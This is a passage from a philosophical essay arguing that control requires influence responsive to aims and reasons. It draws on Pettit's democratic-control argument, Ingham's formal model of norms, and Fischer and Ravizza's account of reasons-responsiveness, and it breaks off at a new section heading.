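# Reason-responsiveness and control: why random influence over an outcome is not control

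## Influence, aims, reasons and three senses of "random"

To control something, in the ordinary sense, is to make it go the way one wants, as a driver makes a car slow down for a junction. Philosophers of action use the notion to separate what people do from what merely happens to them, and writers on free will, moral responsibility and democracy also rely heavily on it. Almost everyone agrees that control involves making some difference to what happens, but they disagree about what else it involves. One answer is that the difference a person makes must be responsive to her aims or to the reasons for acting one way rather than another.

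A driver who presses the brake now and then, without watching the traffic or caring where the car stops, influences the car's path because each press slows it. Yet few people would say that she controls the car. Kelley's *A Control Theory of Action* describes a similar case, in which a driver waving at a friend aimlessly hits the steering wheel with his arm and so moves the wheel without controlling its movement. Both drivers influence the car, and the question is what else control requires.

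### Influence

Influence is difference-making. In its counterfactual form, a person influences an outcome by doing something if the outcome would have been different had she done something else. The probabilistic form is more forgiving. Let *a* be the act she performs, *b* an alternative open to her, and O the outcome. She influences O by doing *a* instead of *b* if

P(O if she does *a*) ≠ P(O if she does *b*).

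Suppose that on a wet road a car has a 90 per cent chance of stopping before the junction if the driver brakes and a 5 per cent chance otherwise. Braking then influences whether the car stops in time, even if the car slides into the junction anyway. The counterfactual form is the special case in which the two probabilities are 1 and 0. Both forms concern what would follow from the act, so correlation alone does not count. A falling barometer, for example, gives a forecaster reason to expect rain but does not affect the weather.

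Both tests are known to fail when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. tsvibt (2022), who writes about the theory of minds and agents, mentions two people who throw rocks at a window at the same moment. Both cause the window to break. But if either rock was enough, the window would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so by the plain test neither thrower made a difference. One can fix the test by asking what each throw would have done if the other person had not thrown. The pedal case doesn't need this fix because only one foot is pressing the pedal.

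The careless braker has as much influence over the car's speed as a careful driver, because the same press of the pedal slows the car by the same amount for both. So the two drivers differ in something other than how much influence they have.

### Control of what, and how much

The careless braker may control her foot perfectly well, since she presses when she decides to press, but she does not control the car's path. Kelley treats control over one's own movements as a special case of a wider relation, in which a person controls the movement of something or someone. The two normally work together, as when a driver controls her left turn by controlling the rotation of the wheel. Control is also relative to a description. If my arm goes up and upsets a cup, I may control the movement as a raising of my arm but not as a knocking-over of the cup. A tennis player can control her winning of the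 match without controlling the minute at which she wins. So we can say whether somebody is "in control" only once we specify what she is supposed to control and under which description.

A person can easily control something related to what she cares about without controlling the thing itself. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a farmer who brings in a great harvest but stays hungry because he cannot cook. The paper defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. The clause about foregone conclusions serves the same purpose as influence does above. Someone whose goal is for the sun to rise tomorrow will reliably get what she wants, but she has no control over the sunrise.

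A person can have the ability in that definition without using it. Shepherd (2013), in *The contours of control*, therefore gives separate accounts of having control and exercising it. To measure how much control a person *has*, we hold her intention fixed, imagine a large and sensibly chosen set of circumstances in which she tries to carry it out, and count how often she succeeds. In Shepherd's example, Bill throws a dart at the bullseye in 100 such circumstances. He hits it 11 times, lands within an inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times. His control is 0.11 by the strictest standard and 0.82 by a lax one, and no number measures his control independently of a standard. A person *exercises* control when she brings her behaviour into line with her intention on a particular occasion, more or less closely, and by the route that normally produces her successes. The condition about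 the route excludes deviant causation, in which an intention brings about the intended result by a fluke.

Shepherd's example of a person who falls short on both counts is Frankie, a hopeless batter with a spasmodic swing. Frankie shuts his eyes, swings hard, intending to hit a home run, and hits one. His intention caused the result he intended, but he would not have hit a home run if the pitch had arrived an inch from where it did, or a mile an hour faster or slower. Shepherd allows that Frankie exercised a small degree of control over the blind swing, but denies that the home run was an exercise of control.

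Because the measure is a success rate, it depends on which circumstances one includes in the set. Another of Shepherd's players, Nic, makes 91 per cent of his basketball free throws but misses when the game depends on the shot and the crowd is screaming. Shepherd says that Nic has one degree of control over his shot when fear and competing desires are absent and another when they are present, and that everyday talk of how much control someone has, without specifying the circumstances, is loose. An undated research poster titled *Control* defines degrees of control by probability. Agents control a state of affairs to the degree that their favourable attitudes towards it, having caused it in a non-deviant way, make it probable. The poster also distinguishes how effective a person's control of an object is from how fine it is and how far it extends, all of which are high for a tightrope walker.

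Kelley compares two more basketball players. One can make an ordinary free throw almost anywhere, tired or fresh, indoors or out. The other can choose to drop the ball cleanly through the hoop or bounce it off the backboard or the front of the rim, but only in very particular conditions. Kelley holds that both have significant control over their shots, but of different kinds. A success rate for one fixed intention reflects the first player's skill but doesn't measure the second's, which is her ability to change what the ball does according to what she wants. According to Kelley, when people nonetheless speak of control as something one either has or lacks, they are assuming some threshold of enough control.

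### Aims and reasons

From here on, "aim" means a state of affairs that an agent or system is disposed to bring about or maintain. This definition is deliberately minimal. A dung beetle with a ball of dung has to leave the pile without circling back, or other beetles may steal the ball. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) cites researchers who watched beetles keep to a set course over stones, through bushes and grass, and across an experimenter's hand. Keeping to a course in this way is enough to count as having an aim. So is a thermostat's disposition to keep a room at a set temperature, which the political philosopher Philip Pettit takes as a model of control.

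On Kelley's stricter account, to aim at something is to represent it "in a positive or to-be-realized manner", and the representation has to belong to the agent and not merely to some part of her. It need not be conscious or put into words, so many animals can have aims, and the fine adjustments in a practised golf swing can be aimed. A sunflower growing towards the sun has no aim in this sense. The choice between accounts matters little when the examples are people pressing pedals, but it matters more when somebody claims that a machine or an electorate controls something.

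Reasons are different from aims. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing something, whether or not the agent recognises it. If a child is on the crossing, that is a reason for the driver to brake, even if she is looking at her phone. A motivating reason is a consideration that someone actually acts on. The two are very often the same, as when the driver brakes because the child is on the crossing.

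Motivating and normative reasons differ in a case that the philosopher Bernard Williams introduced and that an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* retells. A man orders a gin and tonic, receives a glass of petrol with ice in it, and drinks. His motivating reason is that the glass contains gin and tonic, which is false. The glass contains petrol, and that fact is a strong normative reason not to drink. This report follows the philosophers who tie normative reasons to the facts, so we can say that the man acted sensibly but missed the reason that mattered. Other philosophers, the perspectivists, hold that he did have a normative reason to drink, because his belief was reasonable and normative reasons depend on what the agent believes.

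The reasons that favour an action can differ from the reasons for which someone does it, even when that person has made no mistake. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a corrupt finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The tax will also reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it, but that has nothing to do with why she does so. She would presumably have introduced the tax even if it had been bad for children, as long as it was good for the company.

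### Three things called random

Most people would call the careless braking random. But the word has at least three meanings, and people can argue about one and mistakenly draw a conclusion about another.

An act is *haphazard* when it bears no relation to the agent's aims concerning the outcome in question. Suppose a driver taps the brake in time with a song on the radio. The song settles when every tap comes, so chance need not enter into it, and he has no wish about the car's speed that the taps could happen to fulfil. As far as the car is concerned his braking is haphazard, and it is random in no other way. (As far as the beat is concerned he may be in excellent control, which is the relativity to descriptions over again.)

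An act or outcome is *undetermined* when, given the same past and the same laws of nature, it might not have occurred. Suppose a driver sees a child step out and brakes hard, as she would on practically any such occasion, but some process in her brain left a one-in-a-million chance that her foot would not move. Her braking was undetermined, yet it was exactly what her aim and her reasons called for, and the child did not escape harm by luck.

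A result is *accidental* when it matches the agent's aim by luck, as Frankie's home run does. He swung hard in order to hit the ball over the fence, so his swing was not haphazard, and we can suppose that the laws of nature fixed the bat's exact path. The home run was still lucky because hardly any of his other swings would have produced one. An accidental match does not require influence. In another of Kelley's cases, a driver forms the intention to turn the wheel to the left, but before she does anything, a strong wind turns it to the left.

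The careless braker is an example of haphazard influence, so intuitions about her are evidence only about haphazard influence. They do not show that an undetermined choice is out of the agent's control, and some philosophers who believe that it is need a further argument. In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, Dennett (2019) likewise describes free will as a powerful and vulnerable ability to control oneself, and holds that this ability is independent of both determinism and indeterminism. He insists that causation and control are different, citing remote control and ballistic trajectories. A gunner causes the whole flight of a shell but cannot correct it after firing, whereas the pilot of a remotely controlled aircraft can keep adjusting its course.

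### The thesis

The thesis is that an agent controls an outcome only if her influence over it responds to her aims and reasons. Roughly, if her aims had been different, or if there had been sufficient reason to act differently, she would have acted differently, and in a way that suited the change. Haphazard influence fails this condition, however large it is.

"Aims and reasons" covers two different things, since a person can pursue an aim while ignoring good reasons not to. Suppose a man drives far too fast down a narrow street to frighten his passenger. The car does exactly what he wants, and he ignores every good reason to slow down. Most people would say that he controls the car, and might add that this makes his behavior worse. For control in the steering sense, then, it seems enough that the car responds to the driver's aims. Anyone who adds that control must also respond to the reasons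 there are, including those the agent would rather ignore, probably has a purpose other than saying who is driving.

The thesis could be a claim about what the word "control" means. Its truth would then depend on how people use the word, and they use it inconsistently. For example, people say that the moon controls the tides, which a defender of the thesis has to call a figure of speech. tsvibt writes about control at length but admits to having no definition of it, and wonders whether "influence" would be the better word. Chin and colleagues complain that much of the writing on losing control of AI never establishes what control is.

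The thesis could instead be a claim about moral responsibility. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza take it that way with their notion of guidance control, on which a responsible agent acts from a mechanism that is her own and suitably responsive to reasons. The careless braker is a problem for this version, because if she causes a pile-up she is surely to blame for it, though she did not control the car. The natural reply traces the blame back to something she did control, her decision to press the pedal without looking. This reply is plausible, but it means that someone can be responsible for an outcome she did not control, so the thesis could be true of control and still need amendment for responsibility.

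Or the claim could be about what is worth wanting from control, which is close to how Dennett approaches free will. Ordinary usage matters little on this reading. Even if English speakers would say that the careless braker controls the car, that control does her no good by her own standards. A passenger who wanted to get home would do better to decline a brake pedal that she had to press without regard to the road.

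## The argument that control needs a direction

Pettit needed a general account of control to explain what it would take for a people to control its government. He gave one in a 2008 article, "Three Conceptions of Democratic Control", which includes a short argument that influence is not enough for control. The argument supports only part of the thesis, because reasons play no part in it.

### Pettit's argument

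The argument has four steps.

1. One thing has causal influence over another if it makes a difference to it, whatever that difference happens to be.
2. One thing controls another only if its influence tends towards something that fits the controller's own nature, dispositions or interests.
3. A thing can make a difference without tending towards anything of that kind.
4. So a thing can have influence over another without controlling it.

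The first step only defines influence, and the third is hard to deny after one or two examples. The argument depends almost entirely on the second step, and Pettit's cases are best read as evidence for it.

A thermostat that switches the boiler on and off at random, for example, still influences the temperature of a room, since whenever it turns the boiler on, the room gets warmer than it would have been otherwise. But the thermostat is as likely to heat a hot room as a cold one, so its owner would say that it no longer controls the temperature.

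Influence can be regular without being control, as Pettit's case of counter-suggestible influence shows. Suppose a father has great influence over his teenage son, but the son always does the opposite of what his father urges. When the father recommends law, the son applies to art school. This influence is perfectly regular, and a neighbour could use it to predict what the son will do. Yet the father does not control his son's choice of career, because the results go against what he wants. The case counts against the view that the broken thermostat lacks control because its behaviour is irregular, and that fit has nothing to do with it.

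Pettit's political case has the same structure. A government finds out what the people want and deliberately does the opposite. Public opinion then greatly affects policy, since taxes would go up if people wanted them to go down, but hardly anyone would call this democratic control.

If the father realizes that his son does the opposite of what he advises, he can praise art school whenever he wants his son to study law. He then has a good deal of control, although the son is as contrary as before. So whether the father controls the choice depends on how his influence relates to his aims, not just on whether his advice affects the choice. The people could use the same trick on a government that reacted against their votes, if enough of them agreed to vote for what they didn't want, but not on one that reacted against their real wishes.

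Probability helps to show what Pettit's second step adds. According to *democracy setup and control* (2007), a blog post about his theory, Pettit analyses control partly in terms of raising the causal probability that things go as the controller prefers. One rough way to write this, for a result *r*, is

P(*r* if the agent favours *r*) > P(*r* if the agent does not favour *r*),

where the difference has to come about through the agent's influence. The test for influence compared two acts, but this one compares two states of the agent's mind (or, for a thermostat, two states of the sensor). Suppose a working thermostat fires the boiler 99 per cent of the time when the room is too cold and 1 per cent of the time when it is too warm. For the random thermostat both figures are 50 per cent. If an electrician wires the working one backwards, the figures become 1 and 99, and it is in the position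 of the father before he caught on.

The direction can come from the controller's more settled preference, even when the result conflicts with what the controller wants at that moment. Pettit (2019), in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, imagines that you are spending too much on impulsive weekends abroad. You give a friend your passport and tell him to return it only at a week's notice. On Friday you ask for it and he refuses. He is frustrating your present wish, as the perverse government does, but he is also following your instructions, and Pettit holds that your friend does not impose an independent will on you.

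In "Democratic influence", the fourth chapter of *On the People's Terms*, Pettit (2012) divides control into influence and direction, and allows that influence may be merely "wayward". In the next chapter, "Democratic control", he requires that, for a people to have control, citizens use their influence to push the state in a direction they find acceptable, or at least one that those willing to live on equal terms with others find acceptable.

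The book also contains his best-known example, which Ingham (2015) retells in *Theorems and Models in Political Theory*. A man stands in the middle of a junction waving his arms and causes chaos. He influences the traffic but does not control it. A police officer who does the same imposes a pattern on the traffic, and so controls it. An essay published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, adds that the hand signals work only if drivers recognise them as having a meaning and some social authority. The difference between the two cases therefore depends partly on how the drivers respond. An impostor in a convincing uniform would presumably control the traffic too, as long as the cars went where he intended.

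### A direction is not yet a reason

A working thermostat passes Pettit's test, because it influences the temperature and its influence tends towards the setting it is built to maintain. It doesn't recognise anything as a reason, and none of the four steps requires it to. The argument therefore shows, at most, that control needs a direction.

It is unclear where a thermostat's direction comes from. If having an aim is just being disposed to bring something about, then the thermostat wired backwards also has an aim, since it reliably drives the room towards extremes. To say that it has lost control, we have to appeal to what its makers built it to do. Pettit's word "nature" leaves room for this appeal, but without some such limit, any regular influence would count as directed at whatever it regularly produces.

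Ingham (2016), in *Popular Rule in Schumpeter's Democracy*, avoids the difficulty with a narrower definition. An entity controls something if it is capable of having a will about it, and the thing would conform to that will if the entity had one. Rivers and comatose autocrats control nothing, because they are incapable of having a will. The same condition would also exclude thermostats, but it does not exclude an autocrat who is merely indifferent. Suppose he has no opinion on monetary policy, but the head of the central bank would adopt whatever policy he wanted for fear of dismissal. Ingham says that the autocrat has control over monetary policy without exercising it. Borrowing an example from Pettit, he compares the autocrat to a rider who lets his horse go where it likes but could turn it at any time. Even this definition does not require the will to be sensible.

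Requiring responsiveness to reasons would add a sensitivity that thermostats lack. A thermostat set to 20 degrees will keep heating a house while the family is away for a fortnight. The empty house is a good reason to turn the boiler off, but the device responds only to temperature. A person in charge of the boiler could notice that reason and give up the aim of keeping the house warm, which is roughly what philosophers mean by reason-responsiveness.

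Whether control needs this depends on what is being controlled, as another of Ingham's autocrats shows. Before choosing a policy, he asks an adviser how it will affect unemployment. The adviser can convince him of anything, whatever the policy's real effects, so the autocrat's decisions respond very poorly to the actual reasons for and against a policy. Yet a policy goes into effect if and only if the autocrat wills it, so Ingham concludes that he still controls policy. The adviser's manipulation supports this, since he would have no motive to manipulate someone who had no control over the policy. But the autocrat has lost control over unemployment. Similarly, Ingham says that a financially illiterate investor with a self-serving adviser controls his portfolio but not when he retires.

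I think this verdict is right, and it gives people who care only about aims some reason to care about responding to reasons. An agent who is insensitive to the facts can still control what responds directly to her will, but she tends to lose control over the more distant effects of what she does, which are usually what she cares about.

Theorists of moral responsibility such as Fischer and Ravizza also require responsiveness to reasons, since we don't hold a thermostat responsible, however well it works. Pettit needs reasons too, but at a different point in his theory. A driver has more or less one set of aims, but millions of citizens have conflicting aims, so it isn't obvious how their influence could give the state a single direction that they all accept. Pettit's answer is a rule that people arguing in public may offer only considerations everyone can regard as relevant. As he describes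 it, a committee member invites ridicule if she can say only that a proposal would help her own constituents. He thinks that, over time, such argument produces norms that everyone accepts and that constrain what the government may do.

### Ingham's two citizens

Ingham doubts that such norms give citizens the direction Pettit promised. Pettit's theory requires that citizens, as they actually are, be disposed to accept the direction of policy, not merely that they ought to accept it. But his model guarantees only that policy breaks no norm that everyone accepts. A policy could meet that condition and still break, for each citizen, some norm that she accepts and others reject, so that nobody would accept the policy. Pettit replies in effect that everyone will at least welcome the constraint. But as Ingham points out, a student can welcome the university's rules on marking and still not accept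 the mark his professor gave him.

Ingham uses a small formal model to show that the gap allows something odder. A government has three options, *x*, *y* and *z*. The model represents each norm by the set of options it permits.

| Norm | Options it permits |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | *x*, *y*, *z* |
| Fair equality of opportunity | *x*, *y* |
| Difference principle (inequalities must benefit the worst off) | *x* |
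| Meritocracy | *y* |

A citizen finds an option acceptable if every norm she accepts permits it. The government must obey any norm both citizens accept, but otherwise it follows its own preferences, ranking *z* first, then *x*, then *y*. Citizen 2 then changes her mind.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen 1 accepts | efficiency, fair equality | efficiency, fair equality |
| Citizen 2 accepts | efficiency, fair equality, meritocracy | efficiency, difference principle |
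| Norms that both accept | efficiency, fair equality | efficiency |
| Options open to the government | *x*, *y* | *x*, *y*, *z* |
| Policy | *x* | *z* |
| Options acceptable to citizen 2 | *y* | *x* |

At first the shared norm of fair equality rules out *z*, so the government settles for *x*. Citizen 2 objects because *x* violates meritocracy. Then she gives up both meritocracy and fair equality and adopts the difference principle. She now considers *x* the only acceptable policy. If the government had ignored her change of mind, she would have had what she wanted. But fair equality was the only shared norm that ruled out *z*, and it is no longer shared once she gives it up. The government therefore switches to *z*, which she rejected before and still rejects.

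Her attitudes influence policy, since policy changed because they changed. But the influence worked against her, much as the father's advice worked against him. The government was not being contrary, since it obeyed every shared norm before and after the change. Citizen 1 also loses. He accepts *x* and rejects *z*, so after the change *x* is the only policy both citizens accept, and the government abandons it for *z*, which both reject.

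Ingham then looks for a condition that would rule this out. He says a citizen "recognizes a reason" for *x* over *y* when at least one of her norms allows *x* and rules out *y*. This is a reason as she sees it, which need not be a normative reason. Policy is *positively responsive* if it never shifts from *x* to *y* unless some citizen has come to recognise a reason for *y* over *x*, or has ceased to recognise a reason for *x* over *y*. The shift from *x* to *z* in the example fails this condition, because Citizen 2 still recognises a reason for *x* over *z* (now the difference principle instead of fair equality) and nobody has found a new reason for *z*. The government could have met the condition by staying with *x*.

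Ingham proves that if there are at least three options, and policy both obeys every shared norm and is positively responsive whatever norms the citizens hold, then there is a dictator. A dictator here is a citizen whose norms the policy never breaks, whatever anyone else thinks. So a government that obeys shared norms and has no dictator must respond perversely in some circumstances.

The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result about voting rules under which any of three or more options can win. The theorem implies that if no voter can ever get a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking, there is one voter who always gets an option she ranks top. Ingham connects this with norms by turning each voter's ranking into a nested series of norms. The first permits only her top options, the second also permits the runners-up, and so on. A government that chose policy based on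 these norms would in effect be using a voting rule.

Any option could win under this rule, because if everyone ranks *x* alone at the top, everyone accepts the norm that permits only *x*. No voter could gain by misreporting her ranking, either. Suppose a voter's false report moves policy from *x* to *y*. By positive responsiveness, the report must either add a reason for *y* over *x* that her true norms lacked, or remove a reason for *x* over *y* that they contained. In both cases her true ranking placed *x* at least as high as *y*, so she gained nothing. The rule must therefore have a dictator, and Ingham shows that the same citizen also dictates policy when norms are not nested.

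Ingham doesn't think this refutes Pettit. He regards positive responsiveness as less compelling than equality or obedience to shared norms, and suggests looking for a weaker condition that still handles the example. The theorem doesn't establish how often perverse shifts would occur.

One could also question how the model counts norms. Citizen 2 ends up believing that only *x* is permissible, which implies that *z* is not, but the model doesn't count her as accepting the limit "*x* or *y*". If we count people as accepting every weaker limit that their norms imply, both citizens still accept "*x* or *y*", and the government has to stay with *x*. The theorem also fails. Shared norms would rule out exactly those options that no citizen finds acceptable, and the government could choose its favourite among the rest. It would switch options only when somebody had begun to accept the new one or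 stopped accepting the old one, and no citizen would have to be a dictator.

Ingham could answer that Pettit's norms are principles people are willing to argue from in public, and that a convert to the difference principle may well refuse to argue from fair equality. That answer seems fair, but it means the problem comes from binding the government only to the principles citizens share, while ignoring a conclusion they share for different reasons.

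Another remedy is to let policy depend on more than accepted norms, for example on what citizens prefer and how strongly. *Social Choice and Popular Control* (Ingham 2016) develops a formal theory on which majorities can have control even when, for every policy, some majority would prefer a different one. Whichever remedy one favours, the example supports Pettit's second step, because it shows that policy can depend on what people think and still move away from what they want.

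### Someone who wants chaos

Suppose a woman walks into the junction because she wants a traffic jam. She waves her arms at random and causes one. Her influence on the cars looks just like that of Pettit's bystander, but it seems wrong to deny that she controlled anything. If she did control something, then random influence is sometimes control.

The reply is that her waving is random with respect to what each car does but directed with respect to whether there is a jam. She has no control over whether the red van turns left or the taxi stops, because nothing she wants about the van or the taxi affects how she waves. But she chose to wave randomly because it would cause a jam. If she had wanted the traffic to flow, she would have stayed on the pavement, and if the drivers had calmly steered round her, she would probably have tried something else. So she can control whether there is a jam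 without controlling how each car moves.

A drunk who flails about in the same junction and happens to enjoy the resulting traffic jam is different. He would have flailed in the same way if he had hated traffic jams. The outcome matches his wish, but his wish did not affect what he did.

The objection does count against one way of stating Pettit's view. Ingham describes Pettitian control as influence that imposes "a direction or pattern" on a process. If a pattern means visible order, nobody could control traffic by throwing it into disorder. Visible order isn't sufficient for control either. A lorry that breaks down in the left lane sends every car to the right in an orderly way, but the lorry controls nothing. Control depends on whether the result fits the controller's aims, which can include disorder.

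### Someone who tosses a coin

A mother has one concert ticket and two daughters, Ana and Bea. She tosses a coin to decide who gets it, and Ana wins. The mother acted deliberately and for a good reason, since she wanted to be fair, and Ana would not have got the ticket if her mother had given it to Bea. So it may seem that the mother controlled who got the ticket, even though she left it to chance.

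Ana's mother controlled whether there was a lottery and what the odds were, because she could have weighted them towards the younger girl if she had thought that fairer. Her good reasons for holding a lottery did not give her control over who won. Once she had decided to toss a fair coin and abide by the result, Ana's chance was one half whichever girl her mother hoped would win.

Before the toss, she had control in Ingham's sense over who would get the ticket, because she could have handed it to either girl. She gives up that control if she would accept either result, but not if she would quietly make it best of three whenever Bea won, like the rider who lets the horse wander but keeps hold of the reins.

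Pettit defends an arrangement that raises the same issue, an assembly of ordinary citizens chosen by lot. Its members don't face election, so they lack that incentive to respond to the public. They are supposed to decide as the public would because they are a fair sample of it. According to *democracy setup and control*, Pettit's reason for counting this as popular control is that people set up the assembly because they expected it to reflect what they want, and would otherwise have set things up differently. The post objects that the people have no further influence once the assembly is sitting, so they cannot raise the probability that a particular decision goes their way.

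Pettit's point seems right about the design of the assembly, and the post's point seems right about the assembly's decisions. A good sample may well change its mind when the public does, because the same news reaches both. The assembly's opinion is then evidence of the public's opinion, but this doesn't give the public control over what the assembly decides.

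## What it is to respond to reasons

Unlike a thermostat, a person in charge of a boiler can turn it off because the house is empty. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave the most influential account of this ability to respond to reasons in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. They hold that to be morally responsible for an action, a person needs guidance control of it, which she has when the action comes from her own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism.

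The mechanism is the process that actually leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation or a compulsion. To test whether it responds to reasons, we hold it fixed, suppose there had been sufficient reason to do something else, and ask what the agent would have done. Hu (2020), in *Reasons-Responsiveness, Action and Control*, compares two thieves. Chun is penniless and hungry, and steals food from a supermarket. He would not have stolen if he had known of a charity that would feed him, or known that the shop was likely to catch him. Zhong has plenty of money and food but has kleptomania, and he would have stolen whatever reasons there were against it. Most people hold Chun responsible and excuse Zhong.

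Holding the mechanism fixed matters. If Zhong had taken a drug that suppressed his compulsion, he might have listened to reason and left the shop empty-handed. But this would show only that some other process in him responds to reasons, and it was the compulsion that made him steal.

Fischer and Ravizza test the mechanism instead of the whole person because of a type of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. In the version in Fischer's 1982 article *Responsibility and Control*, a neurosurgeon called Black secretly puts a device in Jones's brain. If Jones shows any inclination to vote for Carter, a computer will make him decide to vote for Reagan, and he will do so. Jones decides on Reagan by himself, so the computer never intervenes. He seems responsible for his vote, although he could not have voted for Carter.

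If Jones had had an excellent reason to vote for Carter, Black's computer would still have made him vote for Reagan. So Jones, with the device in his head, does not respond to reasons. His deliberation does, since it would have led him to vote for Carter if the computer had not interfered. As Cyr and Tognazzini explain in *What Time Travel Teaches Us About Moral Responsibility*, this distinction lets Fischer and Ravizza base responsibility on a capacity to respond to reasons while agreeing with Frankfurt that a responsible agent may be unable to do otherwise. Jones has guidance control of his vote but lacks regulative control, which would include the power to guide it another way.

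### How responsive a mechanism must be

A mechanism is *strongly* reasons-responsive if, whenever it operated and there was sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent would recognise that reason, choose accordingly and do otherwise. Saying that a person in control would have acted differently given sufficient reason comes close to requiring strong reasons-responsiveness.

The requirement is too strict, because it excuses weakness of will. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, a paper about autism and the theory, gives the example of a shoplifter who wants to steal something, though not overwhelmingly, and takes it despite knowing that stealing is wrong. Because he recognises a sufficient reason not to steal but doesn't act on it, his mechanism is not strongly responsive, yet he is surely responsible for the theft. The same would be true of everyone who knowingly does wrong.

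A mechanism is *weakly* reasons-responsive if there is at least one possible scenario in which the same mechanism operates, there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent recognises that reason, and she does otherwise. The weak-willed shoplifter passes this test if, for example, he would have left the goods alone with a policeman standing beside him. But so does a much stranger shoplifter, who would refrain only if a teenager were reading *Ham on Rye* at the café next door, which he would take as a reason not to steal. It is hard to believe that this quirk makes him responsible for stealing. Adding a few more reasons of the same sort, such as a red bus going past, would not help.

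Fischer and Ravizza's solution, *moderate* responsiveness, treats recognising reasons and acting on them differently. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out its two conditions:

- The mechanism is *regularly receptive*. There are possible scenarios in which it operates, there is sufficient reason to do otherwise and the agent recognises that reason, and these scenarios form an understandable pattern. Some of the reasons must be moral ones.
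- The mechanism is at least *weakly reactive*. In at least one possible scenario where it operates and the agent recognises sufficient reason to do otherwise, she chooses and does otherwise for that reason. This reason need not be a moral one.

Fischer and Ravizza require an agent to see how reasons fit together, and so to recognise that if one reason is sufficient, a stronger one of the same kind is too. Todd and Tognazzini illustrate this demand for a pattern with a concert ticket that you buy for $50. Suppose you would have recognised $5 million as too much to pay, but not $6 million. Unless you can explain this, you do not seem to understand what makes a price too high.

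They imagine a third party interviewing the agent about real and hypothetical situations and trying to make sense of the answers. The interviewer has to allow for the agent's own preferences, values and beliefs, even unusual ones, but the pattern of answers must also have some minimal grounding in reality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *State of the Art*, a supplement to its entry on compatibilism, describes a woman named Matilda who is enjoying a waltz so much that she would not stop for $100. She needs money and would stop for $1,000. Her answers make sense if she would also stop for any larger sum, but not if she would stop for exactly $1,000 and refuse $1,001.

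*Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, the paper on autism, gives some reason to doubt that the interview tests enough. It cites experiments in which autistic children reasoned well about imaginary situations when the experimenter spelled them out, but had trouble when they had to supply the missing possibility themselves. In a study by Peterson and Bowler, only 44 per cent of the autistic participants who correctly answered a question about what would have happened otherwise also passed a standard test of understanding another person's false belief, compared with 76 per cent of the control group. The paper argues that some autistic people may therefore satisfy Fischer and Ravizza's conditions without being responsible for a range of their actions. This is a large conclusion to draw from such tasks, but the worry about the interview applies to anybody, because the interviewer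 supplies each possibility. A driver could correctly answer that ice on the road would be a reason to slow down, and still never think of ice when she sets out in January.

Fischer and Ravizza hold that acting on reasons requires no such pattern, because reactivity is "all of a piece". If an agent acting on a mechanism can react to one reason to do otherwise, she can react to any other. They think recognising a reason takes a cognitive power, which may work for some reasons and fail for others, whereas acting on a recognised reason takes a general executive power. A single success shows that the agent has this power. A driver who can turn the wheel when she sees a reason to go left can presumably also turn it when she sees a reason to go right, even if she sometimes doesn't.

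This is how they can hold the weak-willed shoplifter responsible. He would have acted on some reasons not to steal, so he had the power to act on the one he ignored. Similarly, Matilda might go on waltzing after hearing that her mother had been badly hurt, while admitting that she ought to stop. This would not show that she lacked the capacity to react to that reason.

### The agoraphobe and the fire

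The philosopher Alfred Mele thinks that one success is too little. In his example, Fred's agoraphobia is so severe that he has not left his house in ten years, despite everything his family has tried, and it makes him miss his daughter's wedding. Fred is even more afraid of raging fires than of going outside, so if his house had caught fire that day, he would have gone out and attended the wedding. His mechanism is therefore weakly reactive, and he seems to meet the other conditions. Yet Mele doubts that Fred is responsible for staying at home, given that he is not responsible for having the phobia.

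Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, accept that Fred is responsible, but deny that this makes him blameworthy. On their view, being responsible means being an appropriate candidate for attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, and whether anyone ought to resent Fred is a further question. They would not blame him, but they still want to distinguish him from a person with a literally irresistible urge, or a person whose brain somebody else is manipulating, because Fred could have acted on a strong enough reason.

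The reply keeps the theory consistent, but it gives "responsible" a fairly thin meaning. Fischer later says, in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* (2006), that he could accept a stricter condition on reactivity, one that uses "spheres of responsiveness". Reactions in the outer spheres, such as Fred's reaction to a fire, would not necessarily show enough responsiveness for responsibility. He admits that the borders between spheres may be hard to draw. He also thinks reactivity could still be all of a piece, since someone who can react to any reason may find it very difficult to do so in a particular situation.

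Once difficulty counts, however, how strong a reason Fred would need to leave home matters more than whether he would leave for *some* reason. This seems right for control, which comes in degrees. Adapting Shepherd's success rates, one could ask how often Fred would go out when he had good reason to. He hardly ever would, so he has very little control over whether he leaves the house, though more than he would have if even a fire could not get him out.

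Michael McKenna's objection concerns the particular reason that a wrongdoer ignores. Suppose that determinism is true, so that the past and the laws of nature settle everything anyone does, and that the weak-willed shoplifter steals although he sees that stealing is wrong. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the objection, he steals again in the nearest scenario in which he has that same reason not to steal. He refrains only when he has some other reason, such as a policeman beside him. So the evidence that he can react to reasons comes from reasons other than the one we blame him for ignoring. He might be able to act on a fear of arrest but never on the thought that stealing is wrong.

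Fischer and Ravizza can answer that someone who can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any, and they say that Fred could react even to the reason he actually had. But McKenna's objection challenges this claim. People do seem to find some kinds of reason harder to act on than others, even when they recognise them equally well. A better test would keep the ignored reason and vary other things. If the shoplifter would have refrained because stealing is wrong had he wanted the item slightly less, he has some capacity to act on that reason.

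This test works only if he would be acting on the same mechanism when he wanted the item less, and it is unclear whether he would be. Fischer and Ravizza rely on examples and intuition to decide when two mechanisms are of the same kind. Ishtiyaque Haji, who has a similar theory, is more specific and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds fixed the desire that leads to the action and the agent's scheme of values. That makes mechanisms easier to identify, but it could rule out the changes in desire that the test needs.

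### Whose mechanism it is

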